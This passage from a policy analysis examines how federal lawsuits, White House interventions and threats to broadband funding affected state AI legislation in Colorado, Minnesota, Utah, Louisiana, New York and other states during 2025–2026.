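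A working group published a draft replacement on 17 March 2026, but companies could not be sure that the legislature would pass it in time. On 9 April, xAI asked a federal court to block the act before it took effect. Proskauer (2026), a law firm that advises employers, thought uncertainty about the replacement was behind the lawsuit.

On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case with its own complaint, which asked the court to declare the act unlawful and prohibit its enforcement. According to PPC Land (2026), this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit to contest a state AI law.

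The department based its case on the Equal Protection Clause, which forbids states to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. Colorado required companies to guard against unintentional disparate impact, as when a hiring program rejects more women than men without taking sex into account. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the state was forcing companies to discriminate, since they would have to correct their results by race or sex. It also objected that Colorado exempted algorithms designed to increase "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination".

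The second objection was stronger, because the state had written different rules for different kinds of discrimination. But a court could have struck out the exemption and kept the rest of the act. The first objection was weaker because the act's definition of discrimination included the word "unlawful". If companies had to prevent only results that other laws already prohibited, the department was in effect objecting to those other laws.

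Equal protection may also have been a convenient choice because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join certain private lawsuits about it, which could have made it easier for the government to show standing. A victory on this theory would have threatened other laws on algorithmic discrimination, but it would have been almost useless against laws on frontier models, chatbots or deepfakes.

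It is unclear whether the Task Force did this. The department's announcement quoted the heads of its civil rights and civil divisions and did not mention the Task Force. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Colorado's act was the only state law Trump had named in the order, so the department had little need for a list to identify it.

According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) in the Jenner & Block commentary, Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court decided the company's request for an injunction, which xAI would make after the state had written its detailed rules. The April block on enforcement therefore seems to have come from this agreement, and was not a ruling that the act was unconstitutional.

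The legislature then replaced SB 24-205 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, before its session ended in mid-May. Bullock expected the Obernolte–Trahan draft to preempt the new law, so the law still places some burden on developers. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on the FTC's criticism of Colorado's rules, which its summary called "already repealed".

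The repeal removed most of the reason for the lawsuit. Courts do not normally rule on a law that a legislature has replaced, so they will probably never decide the department's equal protection argument against SB 24-205. To challenge SB 26-189, xAI or the government will have to show what is wrong with the duties it imposes.

### How much of Colorado's retreat was due to Washington

The Justice Department cannot have started Colorado's retreat. The draft replacement was more than three weeks old when xAI sued and 38 days old when the department joined the case. The Miami Herald (2026) reported at the time that legislation was expected within days. Polis's doubts and the decision to postpone the act predate the executive order.

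Trump's order could still have influenced the working group, which published its draft three months later. Federal pressure had also begun before the postponement in August 2025. Congress had just spent weeks debating the moratorium, and in July the White House had proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. But Colorado's businesses and governor had been demanding changes for over a year, and it was clear without a federal threat that the act would be difficult to apply.

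The strongest evidence of federal influence is that legislators failed to agree on a replacement in August 2025 but succeeded nine months later. The lawsuits may have persuaded some of the act's defenders to accept a weaker law rather than risk defeat in court. But the legislature was short of time anyway, because it had to finish by mid-May and, without a new law, most companies would have had to comply with the old one from 30 June.

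Colorado would probably have narrowed its AI act without the order, though perhaps a little later or by a little less. The case is therefore poor evidence that the administration can make a state abandon a law that the state's leaders want to keep.

### Minnesota and the child safety exemption

Supporters of the order often cited its exemption for child safety laws, but this appears only in the section on legislation, where Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. He placed no such limit on the Task Force or on the conditions for grants. Some conservative commentators replied that officials would leave child safety laws alone anyway. Bullock doubted that a general policy of sparing these laws was workable, because the category is vague and states could rewrite many other AI laws to focus on children.

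A case in Minnesota soon tested this. In May 2026 Governor Tim Walz signed HF 1606, which bans using AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images ("nudification"). Both chambers had passed it almost unanimously. xAI sued on 29 July, three days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026), the court refused to suspend the law immediately and scheduled a hearing for 19 August on a longer-lasting injunction.

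The day before the hearing, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a case without joining it. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department cited Trump's order and argued that Minnesota's law is broader than federal law. The department said, for example, that the state ban would cover a fake image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool but the federal one would not. It also warned states against "excessive measures" that could harm national and economic security.

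In its cautious filing, the department complained about a patchwork of state rules, as Gizmodo notes, but did not explicitly ask the judge to block the law. Its comparison with federal law also proves little, because states can usually go further than Congress unless Congress has said or implied otherwise. The example of the shirtless man is a better argument for xAI's claim that the law restricts too much speech.

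Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defends the law as a measure against child and revenge pornography, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026). His office pointed to the record of xAI's own system, Grok, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. Because the law also protects adults, the administration could say that it isn't a child safety law. Bullock had warned about this ambiguity, and it did not stop the department from citing the order against the law.

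At the hearing, Judge Donovan Frank said he would rule soon, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

Colorado and Minnesota appear to be the only states whose AI laws the department has opposed in court since the order. xAI started both cases, and Colorado's law is the only one the department asked a court to strike down. There is no sign that the department has sued a state on its own initiative or challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's frontier law. In November 2026 it announced another AI task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

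## Whether the threat of preemption made states hold back

The Justice Department has opposed AI laws in only two states, but legislators who expect a lawsuit or the loss of federal money may still weaken a bill or never introduce it. The deterrence claim is that such threats would stop states from legislating even without a valid ban. The total numbers of state bills and laws provide little support for this claim, although some individual bills support it.

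### Bills and laws in 2025 and 2026

New York University's Center on Technology Policy provides the closest like-for-like comparison. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports the Center's count of 109 state AI laws enacted by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that passed any AI laws fell more steeply, from 39 to 29.

Part of that fall is due to when legislatures meet. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they did not meet in 2026. Of the 21 states without a new AI law on 1 July, ten were still in session. Jones (2026) reports in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that one of them, California, has since enacted several. Excluding those ten and the four that did not meet, about seven states finished their sessions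 without passing an AI law. Four states passed none in all of 2025, so the real decline was probably small.

In June 2026 the Associated Press reported that legislators had also introduced more bills than in the year before, including more from Republicans, citing Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum (Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*). *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, counts more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. But introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort, and fewer than 15% become law on average, so these figures are better evidence of interest in AI than of willingness to defy Washington.

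Trackers disagree about the totals mainly because they define an AI bill differently, as their figures for 2025 show.

| Tracker | What it counts | Bills in 2025 | Laws in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | anything related to AI, including study committees, facial recognition and self-driving cars | 1,208 | 145 |
| National Conference of State Legislatures | AI bills of all kinds | over 1,000 | – |
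| National Conference of State Legislatures, narrower list | bills aimed at the private sector | 589 | – |
| NYU Center on Technology Policy | AI laws, with data centre laws counted separately | – | 159 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | bills likely to impose duties on private companies that build or use AI | 210 | 20 |

The Future of Privacy Forum explains its method most fully. Its *The State of State AI* (2025) leaves out criminal statutes, election laws and rules that apply only to government. It was also published before the governors of California and New York had acted on that year's bills. Other trackers' counts also depend on when they were made. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) listed 136 laws on 21 November, nine fewer than the final figure in MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Twenty-three states let bills carry over from 2025 into 2026, so bill totals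 also depend on whether a tracker counts those bills again.

A broad count of laws can also miss deterrence, because a law that sets up a study committee counts as much as the Illinois law on audits of frontier developers. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes that most state AI laws are not very substantive or put no duties on developers and users of AI. States could therefore have passed as many laws as before while avoiding the kind the White House disliked.

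### Calls and memos from the White House

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill that would have made frontier developers publish plans for safety and child protection. On 12 February 2026, the White House office that deals with state governments sent Utah officials a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" without saying what was wrong with it.

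Within days, the Republican majority leader in Utah's House moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The Speaker said he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the bill. Fiefia blamed the memo in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). The bill's Senate sponsor said the White House had raised national security concerns, but the sponsor did not explain them when asked (KUER, 2026).

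In Tennessee, Republican Senator Ken Yager promoted a bill covering both frontier models and companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Two weeks later he backed an amendment that removed the frontier rules, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Yager told a committee on 7 April that the bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House", after a phone call that morning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that White House officials also spoke to legislators in Nebraska, where a Republican bill modelled on California's and New York's frontier laws was also narrowed to cover only chatbots. The White House replied that it was "eager to work with partners" on Trump's national framework.

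Florida's case is less clear. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, wanted an "AI Bill of Rights" that would have required parents' consent before minors used companion chatbots and made companies disclose when a customer was talking to an AI. The state Senate approved it overwhelmingly, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it to a vote. The White House had contacted Perez and his staff to oppose the bill, according to The Daily Signal's *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*. The Senate passed the measure again in a special session in April, and Perez again declined to take it up, this time because nobody had filed a bill before the session began.

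The White House call may have strengthened Perez's opposition, but there is no good evidence that it caused it. He told reporters that his chamber and the White House were "on the same page" about leaving AI to the federal government (News From The States). The leader of the House Democrats, Fentrice Driskell, also worried that separate state rules would create a patchwork (Tampa Bay 28).

On 3 March more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). One of them, Thad Claggett of Ohio, told Axios that he would continue with his bill to deny AI systems legal personhood, but planned to ask the White House for its views once the bill was ready (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026).

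### Bills dropped over broadband money

Louisiana provides the most direct evidence that the threat to broadband grants worked. Jay Luneau, a Democratic state senator, dropped a bill on how insurers use AI after learning that it might put the state's BEAD broadband money at risk. Vincent Cox, a Republican representative, withdrew two bills, one to protect musicians from AI imitations and one to make employers disclose their use of AI. "As much as I like my bills, our rural parishes need broadband," Cox said, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). The Center Square reported that state officials had warned that roughly $800 million was at stake.

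These bills were quite different from the frontier AI laws that federal officials most disliked. The chief of staff at NTIA, the agency that runs BEAD, said the agency wanted to target only a "handful" of state laws, those that directly affect AI's development and success (Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds*). A rule for insurers would probably not have been one of them. But the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for naming the "onerous" laws, so Luneau and Cox had no official list to check, and the delay may have made the executive order a stronger deterrent.

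Other states passed AI laws despite the same risk. Brennen counts at least six new laws in 2026 restricting health insurers' use of AI, including one in Republican-led Iowa. Iowa's legislators faced the same order as Louisiana's, and NTIA has not singled Iowa out since. In Louisiana, however, the office of the state's own governor, Jeff Landry, told legislators that the White House opposed their bills. The threat's effect therefore depended a good deal on who delivered it.

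In Missouri, two Republican senators held up a fellow Republican's bill on liability for harm caused by AI, citing the order and the state's broadband money. Missouri planned to spend $800 million of its $1.7 billion on building networks, which left about $900 million at risk. The sponsor told The Daily Signal that he had responded by pointing to Texas, which had passed AI laws without losing any funding. He also called the White House to defend his bill.

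The threat also seems to have influenced at least one Democratic legislature. MultiState reports that it led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation. In June 2025, before the order, California Assemblywoman Tasha Boerner had already pulled a bill requiring internet providers to offer $15 plans because it put $1.86 billion of the state's BEAD money at risk. But that bill regulated broadband itself, so federal officials had a far better reason to connect it with the grants than they would have with an AI bill.

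If broadband money had been the main influence on states, those with more of it should have passed fewer AI laws. Brennen found some sign of this in July. States with a new AI law had an average BEAD allocation of $742 million, and states without one had $921 million. But nearly half of the gap was due to California, which had yet to pass a law. Moving California to the other group changes the averages to about $780 million and $874 million. (Brennen gives these two figures the other way round, which does not fit the earlier averages.)

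This test is weak because the order threatened only the money left over after construction, and a state's total allocation is a poor guide to that amount. It also treats all AI laws alike. A better test would compare each state's leftover money with what happened to the bills that Washington might have considered onerous.

### How New York's bill was cut back

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not propose her changes until December, the same week Trump signed his order. Her draft replaced the entire bill with text taken almost word for word from California's SB 53 (City & State, 2025).

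Legislators recovered some of what they had lost. They got the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a requirement that companies explain in detail how they will "handle" risks. Hochul's text had only required companies to explain how they would "approach" them. Legislators did not recover the bill's ban on releasing unsafe models, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They also lost a threshold based on computing costs, which would have covered developers that spend heavily but earn little.

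Hochul's stated reason was that the bill was not specific enough. Alex Bores, one of its two sponsors, blamed pressure from large technology companies (Fox News). The other sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, told City & State that technology and venture capital firms had tried to write the state's AI safety rules. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that two industry groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, had asked Hochul to veto the bill.

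But Hochul's draft went further than the state's technology lobby had asked. Tech:NYC had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, according to sources quoted in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. Either other companies had more influence, or Hochul had her own reasons to match California.

None of them cited Trump's order or the loss of federal money as the reason. Hochul presented the law as a response to federal neglect and wrote that Washington "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". She might not have admitted to fearing the White House, but a governor who wanted to avoid a fight with Trump would have been unlikely to sign a frontier AI law eight days after his order.

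Dayen argues in *The American Prospect* that the industry sought federal obstacles to state rules while also lobbying the states to weaken those rules. If so, federal threats and industry lobbying were not really separate causes, and a company could benefit from the threats even when a governor yielded only to the lobbying.

### The move towards chatbot laws

Companion chatbots were the most active subject of state AI legislation in 2026. By July, states had enacted 14 laws on them or on similar products, eight in states where Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers, and six in states where Democrats did. By Brennen's count, only California and New York passed such laws in 2025.

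Trump's order may have helped steer states toward chatbot bills. Its exemption for child safety laws did not bind the Justice Department, but legislators could reasonably take it as a sign of what the White House would tolerate. MultiState describes chatbot bills as a safer path for that reason. Tennessee and Nebraska are the best evidence, because in each state a bill kept its chatbot rules but lost its frontier rules. In Utah, a chatbot bill advanced while the White House blocked Fiefia's (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*).

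States had strong reasons to regulate chatbots anyway. Before the order, the Future of Privacy Forum had named chatbots as a central topic for 2026, after lawsuits and widely reported cases in which chatbots allegedly encouraged young people to kill themselves. The order also exempted data centre infrastructure, but by July 2026 states had enacted 28 laws on data centres, only one more than a year earlier. Florida's bill, which was largely about protecting children, did not benefit from the exemption.

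### Four causes of narrower laws

State AI laws have become narrower, and Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of broad rules against algorithmic discrimination. Possible causes include federal threats, industry lobbying, governors' own doubts and the example of California, and several of these often affected the same bill.

Federal threats could not have started the trend toward narrower state AI laws, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 eight months before the House took up the moratorium. The Future of Privacy Forum found that states were already moving from broad frameworks to narrower transparency rules in 2025, and that none passed a law as broad as Colorado's that year. Federal threats could still have sped up the change, since the moratorium was before Congress for part of that period.

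Illinois helps to separate the effect of federal threats from that of industry lobbying. In 2026 its legislature almost unanimously passed a frontier AI law that included audits. The sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying "we're pretty independent". OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to IAPP. In New York, much of the industry fought the RAISE Act, and the governor cut it back. This suggests that in Democratic-led states the industry's position mattered more than the White House's, though two states are limited evidence, and Illinois could build on laws that California and New York had already passed.

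Copying is easy to prove by comparing texts, but it is weak evidence of motive. Hochul could have borrowed California's wording because companies had accepted it, because it gave them one set of rules, or because she thought it was better. Copying also did not protect bills from federal opposition. The White House intervened against the Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska bills, although all three resembled California's law.

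The best evidence of whether the threat of preemption caused changes would be successive drafts of each bill and records of who asked for each change. The evidence from Tennessee comes close, since there are two versions of the bill and the sponsor said publicly why he changed it. For Utah, there is a memo but no account of what the House leaders discussed, and for New York, there are drafts but conflicting explanations. When legislators never introduced a bill, there is usually no evidence, even though the threat would have deterred them most completely in those cases.

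Even when a threat is documented, the bill might have failed without it. Most bills fail, and Fiefia's still had to pass both chambers. Luneau and Cox are more convincing than most witnesses because they had little to gain by admitting that they gave up bills they supported. Their accounts show that the threat stopped those bills from going forward, but not that Louisiana would have enacted them.

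The White House had more success against frontier bills in Republican-led states. The Utah bill died, and those in Tennessee and Nebraska lost their frontier provisions. By October 2026 only California, New York and Illinois had frontier laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Republican-led states might have been slow to pass such laws even without federal pressure, but all three bills had Republican sponsors, and Tennessee's lost its frontier provisions within hours of a phone call. Federal pressure probably kept at least one Republican-led state from adopting frontier rules in 2026, while doing little to reduce the total number of AI laws.

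The 2027 sessions will provide a further test. If NTIA releases the leftover broadband money or says which laws it considers onerous, Louisiana legislators will know whether their bills put any of that money at risk. If they then reintroduce the bills, that would be good evidence that the risk of losing the money had stopped them.
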